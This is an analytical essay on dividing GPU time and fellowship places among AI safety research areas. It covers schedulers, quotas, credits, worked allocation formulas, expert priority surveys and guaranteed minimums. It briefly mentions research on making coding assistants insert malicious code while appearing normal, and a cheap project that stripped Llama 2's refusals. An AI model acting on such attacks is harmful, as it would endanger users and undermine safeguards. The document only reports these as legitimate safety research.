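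Safety is only part of what NAIRR supports, although a proposal would reserve a share for it. One team used NAIRR's computers to identify agricultural pests and another to plan treatment for cervical cancer. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code while appearing to work normally. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, is using NAIRR to give researchers access to the internal computations of large models. Cornell University received a "startup allocation", which in research computing usually means a small first award, for a simulated environment in which models try to tie and untie knots.

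NAIRR is now moving from a pilot to permanent infrastructure. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre that will run the national portal and coordinate the providers. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then NAIRR had supported more than 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. NAIRR still had no permanent legal status. A bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to grant it earlier that year.

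The US Department of Energy's National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) publishes the criteria for its AI calls. In 2026 it asked reviewers to consider scientific significance, relevance to its mission, technical feasibility, readiness to use a large machine, and the team's plan and track record. Asking about readiness is sensible when GPUs are scarce, but it favours teams that have already used a large machine.

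NERSC guaranteed full consideration to proposals that arrived by 30 April and said it would review proposals on a rolling basis until it had awarded all the computing time. Rolling review lets researchers start sooner, but a reviewer in March can't compare a proposal with those that will arrive in May. If reviewers set the standard too low at first, the computing time runs out before some of the best proposals arrive, while too high a standard leaves some computing time unawarded.

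An allocation limits how much computing time a team can use over a year, but the team may still have to queue on any particular day. Allocations also depend on forecasts of what teams will need, which are hard to make for research. Teams have good reason to ask for more than they expect to need, because running out could end the project and having time left over does them no harm. If teams typically use 80% of what they receive, a centre can award 125% of its capacity and still expect to fit everyone in. If they all use their full allocations one year, the queue gets longer.

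### Credits and prices

In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab began offering safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (further training) existing models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The maximum is somewhat less than one Anthropic fellow's compute budget.

The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. Thinking Machines suggests topics such as safeguards that survive further training, filters for hazardous training data, and ways to estimate the worst harm a model could do after its release. It says the list is deliberately incomplete, but giving the grants as Tinker credits still narrows the choice. Researchers can use the credits directly to test whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, but cash would be more useful for training a small model from scratch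 or studying AI law.

A fixed sum in credits also buys less computing time if prices go up. After a 25% price rise, $50,000 buys a fifth less. If the allocation is in GPU-hours, the provider carries this risk instead of the researcher.

Clusters can also charge their users. Colorado State University's cluster for its AI faculty was free while staff learned to run it, but the university expected to start charging by the end of summer 2026 (*Saidie Cluster*). Charging makes researchers consider whether an experiment is worth the money. But lab budgets differ greatly, so a well-funded lab running a routine experiment can outbid a poorer lab with a better idea. If budgets were similar, the labs that paid most would probably be those with the best use for the GPUs.

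In January 2026 Ellen Zegura, a senior official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), said the agency would be "priced out" of the highest-end computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wanted NSF to provide broad access to the level just below, where she expected more opportunities for new ideas. This leaves a gap at the highest level for safety research, because results from small models may not hold for the largest ones.

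### What each method does when GPUs are scarce

Queues, quotas, credits and prices have different effects when people need a large block of GPUs, when everyone wants to run jobs at once, and when some users leave their share idle.

| Method | Large experiments | Deadline rushes | Idle capacity | Hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue with fair share | Possible, but many GPUs must come free together | Everyone waits longer | Low while anyone has work waiting | Costs the group priority later |
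| Fixed quota | Impossible above the quota without an exception | Each team keeps its quota but can't exceed it | High if others can't borrow unused GPUs | Free to the team |
| Credits | Possible if the grant is big enough | Small effect on other grantees unless the provider is full | The provider can sell what grantees don't use | Teams may save credits for too long |
| Prices | Open to anyone who can pay | The price can rise, so some users wait | The price can fall to attract users | Expensive, but less of a deterrent to rich groups |

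In the two weeks before a conference deadline, a cluster of 256 GPUs supplies about 86,000 GPU-hours. If 20 labs each want 8,000, the cluster can meet little more than half of the demand, whatever order the jobs run in. CAIS warns that users may be unable to book GPUs in advance at these times, and that the order of jobs may depend only on Slurm, the scheduling software. Kempner reserves GPUs for some large projects but may pause those reservations for the last two weeks to free GPUs for everyone else. A higher price during the rush would encourage groups without a deadline to wait. Cloud credits let researchers avoid the rush on their own cluster, but only if the cloud has GPUs to spare. Nvidia's finance chief said in November 2025 that the clouds had sold out.

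Quotas can leave GPUs unused even when people are waiting. If CAIS had divided its 256 GPUs permanently among 20 labs, and each lab had kept its share busy 60% of the time, about 295,000 GPU-hours would have gone unused every 120 days. A ceiling on use is less wasteful than a fixed division. *P1-Owned Compute Resources*, from the Pioneer Centre for AI in Denmark, sets a maximum of 50% of the available GPUs and 72 hours per job. This leaves half the cluster free for others, but that half stands idle if only one person has work to run over a weekend.

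Fixed quotas ration storage better than a queue would, because a file takes up space until someone deletes it, whereas a GPU is available again as soon as a job ends. CAIS gives each user 500 GB, according to CAIS's *Storage*.

Users can also hoard GPUs by requesting them before they are ready or asking for more than their program needs. Slurm's classic method counts the computing time a job reserves, even if the job uses it poorly. CAIS tells its users that asking for too many GPUs will lower their group's priority faster, but a group with no more work planned has little reason to care. In Syracuse University's *Research Computing Updates*, staff ask people not to claim any of the university's 16 H100s early, and limit jobs to three days so that a few long runs can't occupy all the cards for weeks.

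Time limits also help large jobs start. Suppose all 256 GPUs are busy with 48-hour jobs that end at evenly spaced times. About 5.3 GPUs come free each hour, so a job that needs 64 waits 12 hours while the scheduler sets them aside. The reserved GPUs stand idle until the job starts, wasting 384 GPU-hours. If jobs lasted a week, the wait would be 42 hours and the waste 1,344 GPU-hours. A scheduler can reduce this waste by fitting short jobs into the gaps. It can avoid the waste entirely by giving every free GPU to small jobs, but then the large job may never start.

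Researchers can get around a time limit by checkpointing, which means saving a job's progress so that a later job can continue it. A 30-day run then becomes fifteen 48-hour jobs, each of which may have to queue. If the run used 64 GPUs on a 256-GPU cluster shared equally by 20 labs, the lab would be using 25% of the cluster while entitled to 5%. Under the classic formula, its score would eventually fall to about 0.03.

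Taking runs like this out of the ordinary queue is simpler. Harvard University's 2026 Accelerator Awards give faculty across the university up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, or about 46,000 GPU-hours, according to *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*. That is more than an average lab's four-month share of CAIS's 256 GPUs. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, Slurm considers jobs with a reservation before it compares ordinary priorities, so the people who grant reservations can override the fair-share formula.

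The number of GPUs a safety cluster should reserve depends on how much important work needs them in large blocks. One project that CAIS supported got Meta's Llama 2 model to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests, on a budget of a few hundred dollars. An ordinary queue works well for experiments of that size. Reserving 64 of the cluster's 256 GPUs for a month would leave a quarter fewer for everyone else, so the committee would need good reason to think the large run was worth more than the many small ones it displaced.

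## By what criteria should a pool be divided among research areas?

Dividing places or compute among research areas requires the same kind of comparison as reserving GPUs for one large run, and allocators often have to make it before they know who will apply. MATS relied on judgement to build its portfolio of mentors. Funders who want to make their reasoning explicit often begin by asking how important, tractable and neglected an area is.

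### The three criteria

Holden Karnofsky developed these criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving, according to the wiki entry *ITN framework*. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave them exact definitions, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted:

importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

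neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and gives the marginal value, which is the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose 50 people work on a problem, solving 1% of it is worth 20 points, and 10% more researchers would solve another 1%. Importance is then 20 and tractability is 0.1. One more researcher is a 2% increase, so the marginal value is 20 × 0.1 × 2 = 4 points. If 500 people already worked on the problem, one more would be a 0.2% increase and would add only 0.4 points.

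A very important area can still deserve nothing from the next pool if it already has plenty of people. It may also need something the pool doesn't contain. For example, if its researchers are all waiting for access to a model that the developer won't share, more stipends will do little for them.

The criteria are only a means of estimating marginal value. *Evaluation frameworks* points out that the goal is to know how much good an investment will do, and that the usual framework doesn't quite match this. An allocator who can estimate a particular project's benefit directly doesn't need the three terms. Scoring neglectedness separately also risks counting it twice, because people tend to take "tractable" to mean how much progress one more person could make, which already depends on how crowded the field is.

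The approach usually assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each extra researcher adds less than the one before, typically because the earliest researchers take the best problems. *Against neglectedness* warns against taking this for granted. An area may have no researchers because nobody has found a good way to work on it, in which case the first to join may achieve less than the tenth.

### Moving places until they are worth the same

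If returns diminish, the allocator should move places between areas until the last place in each is worth the same. Suppose one more place in evaluations is worth 5 points and the last place in interpretability is worth 3. Moving that place to evaluations gains 2 points. Each such move makes evaluations more crowded and interpretability less so, which narrows the gap. An area should get nothing if even its first place is worth less than the last place elsewhere.

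Take three areas with weights of 6, 3 and 1, where the weight w combines how important an area is with how easily it makes progress. If x places in an area are worth

w × ln(1 + x/10),

then one more place is worth about

w / (10 + x).

Setting this equal to the same number, λ, in every area gives x = w/λ − 10. The three shares must add up to the pool of 100 places, so 10/λ − 30 = 100 and 1/λ = 13. The areas get 6 × 13 − 10 = 68 places, 3 × 13 − 10 = 29, and 13 − 10 = 3.

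With a pool of 50, the same calculation gives the third area −2 places, which is impossible, so the allocator drops that area and recalculates for the other two. They get about 37 and 13 places. The last place in each is worth about 0.13 points, while the first place in the third area would be worth only 0.10.

| Pool | Weight 6 | Weight 3 | Weight 1 | Value of the last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
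| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 37 | 13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 68 | 29 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 128 | 59 | 13 | 0.04 |

The third area gets its first place only when the pool is larger than 70. A funder whose budget has been halved can therefore have good reason to stop funding one area instead of halving them all, unless it has guaranteed each area a minimum.

An allocator who gets the weights roughly right loses very little by dividing places in proportion to them instead of calculating the optimum. The best division of 100 places is worth 16.67 points. Dividing them in proportion to the weights, 60, 30 and 10, gives 16.53, less than 1% worse. An equal split gives 14.66, which is 12% worse, and putting everyone in the top area gives 14.39.

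The formula also assumes that the areas are equally neglected, because the 10 in it acts like ten people already working in each area. If the areas instead start with 60, 10 and 2 people, the first extra place is worth 6/60 = 0.1 in the most important area, 3/10 = 0.3 in the second and 1/2 = 0.5 in the third. The first 28 places then go to the second and third areas, 20 and 8, and the most important area gets none. With a pool of 50, the split is about 13, 27 and 10. The third area, which dropped out before, now gets a fifth of the places under the same weights.

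### Where the simple rule needs help

Nobody knows the true weights. Suppose the allocator thinks the top two areas are equally likely to have weights of 6 and 3 or of 3 and 6. A 68–29–3 split, which assumes the first possibility, gives 16.67 points if that assumption is right and 14.59 if it's wrong, an average of 15.63. Using the average weight of 4.5 for both areas gives each 48 or 49 places and about 16.16 points in either case. This kind of uncertainty favours a more equal division, though it doesn't justify a larger share for an area that everyone agrees is unimportant.

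The same reasoning can support research that will probably fail. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, a programme that draws on other disciplines to study AI risk. The funder thought some of the "blue sky" research PIBBSS supports had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if easier approaches failed. An area with a 5% chance of mattering and a weight of 20 if it does has an average weight of 1. In a single round, the allocator should treat it like an area whose weight is certainly 1. Over several rounds it may deserve more, because a few early places could reveal whether the area matters.

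Very small groups are another difficulty, since three people in the third area may be too few to share tools, review each other's work or keep a mentor interested. If the area produces nothing with fewer than five places, the allocator has to compare whole allocations, because the first place alone would look worthless. Giving the area five places and dividing the rest between the other two is worth slightly more than leaving it out. This is still true if the minimum is six places, but not if it is seven. Compute has similar thresholds. A training run given half the GPU-hours it needs may produce only a partly trained model, which is seldom of much use.

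An area can also run out of good mentors or applicants. If the top area can take only 40 people, the best division of 100 places becomes 40, 50 and 10. The third area's share more than triples, although the area itself has not changed.

The example adds up the value of each area separately, but research areas affect each other. Better interpretability tools might help overseers notice when a model is deceiving them. If five people in the third area made the top area's work 10% more valuable, they would add about 1.2 points there, three times what they contribute directly. Such an area could deserve places even if it needed a team of ten. But two areas that would find the same flaws in the same models should share one curve of diminishing returns, because each researcher added to one reduces the value of adding another to either.

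### Where does one area end and another begin?

The programmes divide the field differently. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks, including strategy, security, biosecurity and field-building. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, a call from the fellowship programme Pivotal, lists four areas: technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, and the overlap of AI and biology. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* groups some of the camp's 2025 projects under "Stop/Pause AI", a heading that neither of the others uses.

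Relabelling research areas should not change how places are allocated, but it easily can. Suppose the allocator splits the top area of the earlier example into two and asks experts to rate each half. They may well rate both halves as important as the original and give each a weight of 6. The formula then assigns 42 places to each half and 16 to the second area, and the third gets none. Splitting the top area has raised its total from 68 places to 84, though the work is the same. To avoid this, the allocator has to divide the original weight, and the people already in the area, between the halves.

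How neglected a research area looks depends on how broadly it is defined. "Technical safety" may look well staffed at Pivotal even if nobody there works on one of the approaches within it. A narrower category can make neglect look worse than it is.

### The case for diversity

Philosophers of science have long studied a version of this problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses the eighteenth-century dispute over burning as an example. Most chemists had believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier explained combustion by oxygen. Kitcher imagines the balance of evidence tipping towards Lavoisier's theory at a single moment in 1787. If every chemist rationally works on the theory the evidence favours, the whole profession changes sides almost at once. Each chemist has a good reason to switch, but the community would do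 better to keep a few people on the other theory in case it turns out to be right.

Suppose ten researchers can use two methods (the numbers here are invented). If all ten work on method A, it has a 55% chance of success. If six work on A and four on method B, A has a 50% chance and B has a 25% chance. The split gives a 62.5% chance that at least one method works, assuming they succeed or fail independently. The last four researchers would add only 5 percentage points to A's chance, so they are more useful on B, even though it is the worse method. This is the rule of equal marginal values again, with the chance of a discovery in place of points.

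Researchers who all want to use the best method won't reach that split by themselves, but Kitcher argues that ambition can help. If a successful team shares the credit equally, each of ten people on A can expect 5.5% of a prize. Someone who leaves to work alone on B, with perhaps an 8% chance of success, can expect 8%, so researchers will spread out even if they only want the prize.

Self-interested researchers don't spread out quite correctly, because each compares average shares of the credit, while a planner compares what one more person would add. Suppose six people work on method A and four on method B. Each person on A expects 8.3% of a prize, and each person on B expects 6.25%. If seven people on A would have a 52% chance of success and three on B would have 21%, someone on B will switch to A, and then nobody gains by moving again. The switch lowers the overall chance of success from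 62.5% to about 62.1%, so in this example self-interest does almost as well as a planner but puts slightly too many people on the popular method.

Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, distinguishes the question of which distribution is best from how a community can reach it, and argues that institutions inside and outside science matter as well as the "invisible hand" of individual choices. This applies to AI safety, where even an ambitious fellow can't pursue an unpopular method if no mentor offers it. The programme's choice of mentors therefore determines which methods fellows can choose from.

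Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists moving over a grid in search of good approaches to a topic. Each square stood for one approach, and its height showed how significant the results would be. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, while "mavericks" avoided them. The mavericks found more of the high squares, and adding some of them to a group of followers improved the group's results.

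Two papers challenged this in 2015. Thoma, in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, noted that Weisberg and Muldoon's model seemed to imply that a community should consist entirely of mavericks, which would leave no division of labour to defend. She thought implausible assumptions were responsible. Scientists in the model could see and move to only the neighbouring squares. When Thoma let them look and travel farther, a mixture did better, with some scientists exploring distant approaches and others working close to what was already known.

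In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified errors behind the original conclusions and showed that deliberately looking for novelty is not always the best way to search. They also argued that there is reason to doubt how much scientists gain by learning from each other in more complicated landscapes.

Kitcher's argument is more useful to a funder than the landscape models, because it depends mainly on diminishing returns and on the methods not failing together. It supports spreading a pool over several approaches, but a funder can't use it to calculate shares without knowing how each approach's chance of success rises with resources, which nobody knows for AI safety. The landscape models suggest that the benefits of rewarding novelty depend on how well researchers can judge approaches beyond their own and how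 sharply results differ between similar approaches. Funders know little about either.

Kitcher's kind of diversity is fairly narrow. *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) describes it as a variety of theories or methods aimed at a common problem, and distinguishes it from two other traditions in the philosophy of science. A programme could recruit from thirty countries and still have everyone use the same method.

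### Asking experts for the weights

Since nobody can measure the weights, planners often ask experts. The most systematic attempt is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think-tank. It divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and asked researchers to rate their agreement with two statements about each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the sub-area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that roughly another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

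O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key papers on the topics, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants rated only subjects they knew, so just over five people assessed each sub-area on average. The team left out of the ranking any sub-area with two or fewer ratings on either question. They multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

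| Sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling patterns on particular tasks | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
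| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The first sub-area is about forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow. Six of the top ten concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

The order within the top five is very fragile. If one of the three people who rated the top sub-area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have ranked third. Overseeing agents had nine raters, so its score is better supported than any of those above it. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional, which seems right, because the broad preference for practical evaluation and monitoring over theory is more believable than any single rank.

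An allocator also has reasons not to use promise scores as weights. The scale records agreement, so an area that could prevent half of all severe harm and one that could prevent a tenth may both get a 5. If an allocator put the top five scores into the earlier formula with a pool of 100, each area would get between 19 and 22 places, so the survey would have almost no effect on the division. The experts were also rating subjects in their own field, which people tend to think important. Of the 53 experts, 52 found at least one direction both important and tractable, but this is less encouraging because most had probably chosen to work on it.

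The survey's ratings don't include neglectedness, meaning how much money and how many people each area already has. Its advice to funders does describe evaluations, oversight tools and test environments for multiple agents as undercapitalised. The question about an extra $10 million may also capture some neglectedness, since experts know roughly how crowded their subject is. The survey covered only technical work, so it can't help MATS decide between a governance mentor and an interpretability mentor.

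Expert ratings can help with setting minimum sizes. Experts rated eight sub-areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. These include security engineering, such as protecting supply chains and confidential computing (which shields data while a machine is using it), and work on understanding models deeply, such as eliciting information that a model has learned but that doesn't appear in its output. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes over two to five years for the security work. A small funder that divided its money evenly among these sub-areas might achieve very little in any of them.

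The AI security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Introducing AI Security Priorities*. The most cost-effective areas were shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents, while the most important tended to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. An allocator therefore needs to know whether a list ranks areas by total importance or by the effect of the next dollar, because the two rankings can have quite different top tens.

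Policy organisations already use this kind of evidence to advise governments. IAPS cited its survey when it recommended goals for the US government's 2025 AI research plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* also asks for federal support, citing "substantial expert consensus" about priorities. Five ratings per sub-area would be weak evidence of a consensus.

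### What the Singapore Consensus adds

At a larger meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from academia, industry and government agreed on which technical safety problems were worth studying, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that they came from 11 countries. The *Consensus* divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

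It is a good list of candidates. An area that people from competing companies and countries all consider worthwhile probably deserves some share of the pool. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the list doesn't explicitly rank the areas, so an allocator with 50 places can't use it to decide which to leave out. Selecting areas by agreement is also likely to exclude the unpopular methods that Kitcher wanted a few people to keep working on.

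Companies write shorter lists of priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI's priorities for its fellowship include safety evaluation and the oversight of agents, and it prefers empirically grounded work. Those two priorities match the survey's top group well. Interpretability isn't among the priorities named, but it is on Anthropic's list, along with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study that flaw. The two companies don't necessarily disagree, because if one already supports a lot of interpretability work, the other may do more good in other areas.

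### How quickly do the weights change?

A list of research priorities can go out of date within a year or so. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer models in detail and turned to more immediate safety problems, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A planner who read this in December 2025 might well have given ambitious interpretability less weight.

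In 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons in large language models have one central meaning, and that the outlook for interpretability may be far better than he had feared. Preliminary audits of one model suggested that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this important work but doesn't think it means that interpretability will soon be solved. He also reports that some interpretability researchers were much less excited than outsiders.

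If Cammarata is right, that doesn't necessarily mean the area should get more places. Researchers could make faster progress, which would make an extra place more valuable. But if the remaining problems turn out to be easy, a smaller group may be able to solve them, and the next place would be worth more in another area. The allocator needs to know whether the discovery has increased or reduced the amount of work left to do.

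*A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. It finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide, and that one often follows the other by years. An allocator who copies the present distribution may therefore be copying judgements made several years ago.

### Where the fellowship projects are

Comparing expert priorities with what new researchers work on requires a count of projects. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected public lists of projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each project or stream with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet on a line of research, and so reads the collection as showing where the field is betting when it trains newcomers.

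The method is useful because it looks at what mentors offer instead of what organisations say they value, and because it covers programmes with quite different priorities. But the count depends heavily on how projects are labelled. The first of the 137 projects in SPAR's *Research Projects* for spring 2026 looks inside models for signs of deception and power-seeking, to stop an agent before it acts. SPAR files it under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. A reader could count it as one project in each area, as a third of a project in each, or as one project in whichever area seems to be the main one.

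Projects also vary in size, so an area's share of projects can differ from its share of working time. Suppose one programme lists 100 part-time projects, 20 of them in interpretability, each with two people working a quarter of the week. Another lists 20 streams, 10 of them in interpretability, each with four full-time fellows. Interpretability then has 25% of the projects but, if both programmes last equally long, 38% of the working time. Compute per fellow also varies. Pivotal's minimum of £2,500 for nine weeks is well below what MATS gave its fellows in summer 2026.

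MATS's summer 2026 streams for empirical applicants can be roughly compared with the survey. Control and oversight had the most streams, followed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and then interpretability, which had dominated in winter 2023–24. Security had only two. The surveyed experts also ranked evaluations and the oversight of agents near the top, so MATS mentors and the experts seem to favour similar work.

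This kind of agreement doesn't show where the next place should go. The experts answered in early 2025, and if mentors have since moved into evaluations, an extra evaluations fellow is probably worth less now than the survey suggests. The small number of security streams could be a gap that MATS should fill, or a sensible response to work that needs more money and time than a 12-week fellowship can offer. To tell which, a planner would also have to count the people already doing security research inside AI companies, who don't appear in a list of fellowship projects.

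## What does a guaranteed minimum for each research area gain and cost?

In the three-area example, the area with the lowest weight gets 3 of 100 places, and none if the pool shrinks to 70. A *minimum-coverage rule*, or floor, guarantees an area at least a set share of the pool, even when the calculation would give it less. Whoever sets a floor has to decide how large to make it and what to do if too few good people apply to fill it.

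### Hard floors, soft floors and ceilings

Suppose a programme reserves 20 places for governance and only 12 qualified people apply. Under a *hard floor*, it has to fill all 20, so it also admits eight weaker applicants. Under a *soft floor*, governance applicants have priority for the 20 places, and the programme releases the eight unfilled places to other areas. It needs to release them fairly early, because strong applicants in those areas may otherwise accept offers elsewhere.

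The way a programme counts reserved places can matter as much as their number. Suppose an area would win 15 of 100 places in open competition and has a guaranteed minimum of 20. If the 15 count towards the minimum, the area gets five more places, for a total of 20. If the programme instead fills 80 places by open competition and reserves the other 20 for the area, the area wins about 12 of the 80 and ends up with 32.

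A *ceiling* limits how much of the pool an area can take, but a ceiling on the largest area may do little for the smallest. In the example, capping the top area at 50 places frees 18, but the best use of them is to give 13 or 14 to the second area and only four or five to the third. MATS faced a similar choice when it wanted to make interpretability less dominant. Cutting interpretability places could have added places for evaluations and none for governance.

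### The price of a floor

The third area has a weight of 1, and x places there are worth ln(1 + x/10). With a floor of 20, the allocator divides the other 80 places between the top two areas, which have weights of 6 and 3. Setting their marginal values equal gives

6 × (80 + 20)/9 − 10 ≈ 57 places

3 × (80 + 20)/9 − 10 ≈ 23 places

The guaranteed minimum lowers the total value from 16.67 points to 16.09. Without it, an allocator could reach 16.09 with about 93 places, or about seven fewer.

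| Floor for the third area | Best split | Cost in places | Pays if the area's true weight is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67, 28, 5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 63, 27, 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 60, 25, 15 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 57, 23, 20 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 50, 20, 30 | 15.1 | 2.1 |

Small floors reduce the total value very little, because they move only a few places and the last place in each area is worth about the same near the best division. The loss grows quickly as the floor rises, and doubling the floor from 10 to 20 more than quadruples it.

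The last column covers the possibility that the allocator has underrated the third area. A floor of 20 takes 17 places from the top two areas, which lowers their score by 1.41 points. It adds 0.84 points to the third area for each unit of that area's true weight, so it is no better than having no floor if the weight is about 1.7. At that weight, the ideal number of places for the third area would be about 11. Twenty would be ideal if the weight were 2.7.

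These figures assume that the area can find 20 good people. If it can find only 12, a soft floor splits the places 62, 26 and 12, and the loss falls to 2.5 places. A hard floor, which also admits eight weaker entrants, loses about 11 places if those eight achieve nothing and 7.3 if they are as productive as everyone else. The soft floor is clearly better unless the allocator has reason to doubt that those eight are weaker.

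### When is a floor worth paying for?

A planner who has already averaged over the possible weights doesn't need a floor as insurance against not knowing the true ones, though people often defend floors that way. Suppose the third area's weight has an 80% chance of being 0.5 and a 20% chance of being 3. The average is 1, so the area still gets three places. A floor of 20 would gain about 1.1 points if the weight is 3 and lose about 1.0 if it is 0.5. On average it loses 0.58 points, the same as if the weight were certainly 1.

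A funder might accept that loss to avoid the worst outcomes, just as people pay for house insurance that costs them money on average. This makes most sense if each area guards against a different kind of failure and any one of those failures could be catastrophic. But in that case, the formula should not value each area separately and add up the results. A funder who can correct the formula should do so first, because the corrected version may give the small area more places without a guaranteed minimum.

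A better reason for a floor is that the weights may be biased. Suppose the third area's true weight is 3, but the selectors mostly work in the other two areas and give it a 1. Their mistake loses 1.11 points, and a floor of 20 recovers about 99% of that. Such bias is plausible when a few specialists do the rating. MATS accepts some mentors rated between 5 and 7, which gives some of the protection of a floor without setting a fixed minimum.

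If the same panel sets both the weights and the floor, though, the floor will probably have the same bias as the weights. A floor helps more if someone outside the panel sets it, or if the panel sets it before seeing the applications. It is easier to agree that governance deserves a tenth of the places before anyone knows which interpretability researcher will miss out.

Floors can also preserve expertise through a bad year. If the pool drops from 100 places to 50, the simple rule gives the third area nothing, and its only mentor may leave the field. Keeping five places there gives up 0.26 points, about the value of two of the 50 places. If the pool then recovers and the weights haven't changed, having the area available adds only 0.03 points a round, so making up the loss would take seven or eight rounds.

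The case for a minimum is much stronger if the area could become more important. If its weight rises to 3 by the next round, having people ready to work on it is worth 1.67 points. Counting only that round, the five places are worthwhile if the chance of such a rise is above about 14%. Opinions about ambitious interpretability have shifted in both directions since late 2025, so a change on this scale is plausible. The calculation assumes that a programme couldn't restart the area at short notice, so it supports floors on mentors and places more than floors on compute. GPU-hours can be restored the next month, but a mentor who has taken another job may not return.

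A temporary floor can also show whether an untried area deserves more. Take the earlier case in which the third area's weight is either 0.5 or 3. If one round with 20 places showed which weight was correct, the allocator could then choose the right split and gain about 0.30 points a round on average. Two later rounds would make up for the initial loss of 0.58 points. But 20 places might not settle the question, and the three places the area would have received anyway might show almost as much. A floor set up for this purpose should have an end date, since its value comes from the decision that follows.

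### Weaker entrants, new labels and long lists

Critics object that a floor admits weaker people. A soft floor answers much of this objection, but its effect depends on who decides which applicants are qualified. If reviewers who undervalue governance pass only four of the 12 applicants, the programme releases 16 reserved places instead of eight, and the floor has little effect. A soft floor therefore protects an area better against a low weight than against hostile reviewers. Letting governance specialists decide who is qualified would help, though they may be too generous to their own field.

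The reviewers' scores may also be misleading. MATS's common score, for example, gives little weight to mathematics. If an area needs skills that the score mostly ignores, some of its low-scoring applicants may be good at the work. A hard floor would let them in, along with people who really are weak.

Reserved places also give applicants a reason to relabel their projects, which does the most harm when many people already want to work in the neglected area. Suppose a programme reserves 20 places for governance, and eight interpretability researchers present their work as governance. If only 12 real governance researchers apply, the eight take places that a soft floor would have released anyway, and the main harm is that the programme overcounts the governance work it supports. If 20 real governance researchers apply, each relabelled project that wins a place displaces one of them.

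Some projects that look relabelled have really changed subject, which the floor should encourage. Reviewers can usually tell by asking what question the project would answer and who would use the result. Floors on mentors' streams are harder to exploit than floors on projects, because mentors have public records and can't easily pass as governance researchers for one application.

Guaranteed minimums can also multiply, because every area without one has a reason to ask for one. A programme that agrees each time ends up with an overall split that nobody chose. If each of MATS's seven tracks were guaranteed 10% of 120 places, the guarantees would take up 84 and leave 36 for the best remaining applicants in any track. Splitting one track in two, with 10% for each half, would leave only 24 open. Regional quotas would reserve still more places, although one fellow could count towards both a track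 minimum and a regional one.

### How a floor can break a match

Minimums raise a further problem for fellowship programmes, because applicants and mentors both have preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to join an evaluations stream with two seats, and its mentor wants both of them, but the programme requires at least one fellow in its governance stream. If it sends Ben there, an evaluations seat stays empty even though Ben and the evaluations mentor would both rather match. The same happens if it sends Ana. Every assignment that meets the minimum leaves such a pair, so no stable match can meet it. Ben may also turn down the governance place, leaving the programme with one fewer fellow and its minimum still unmet.

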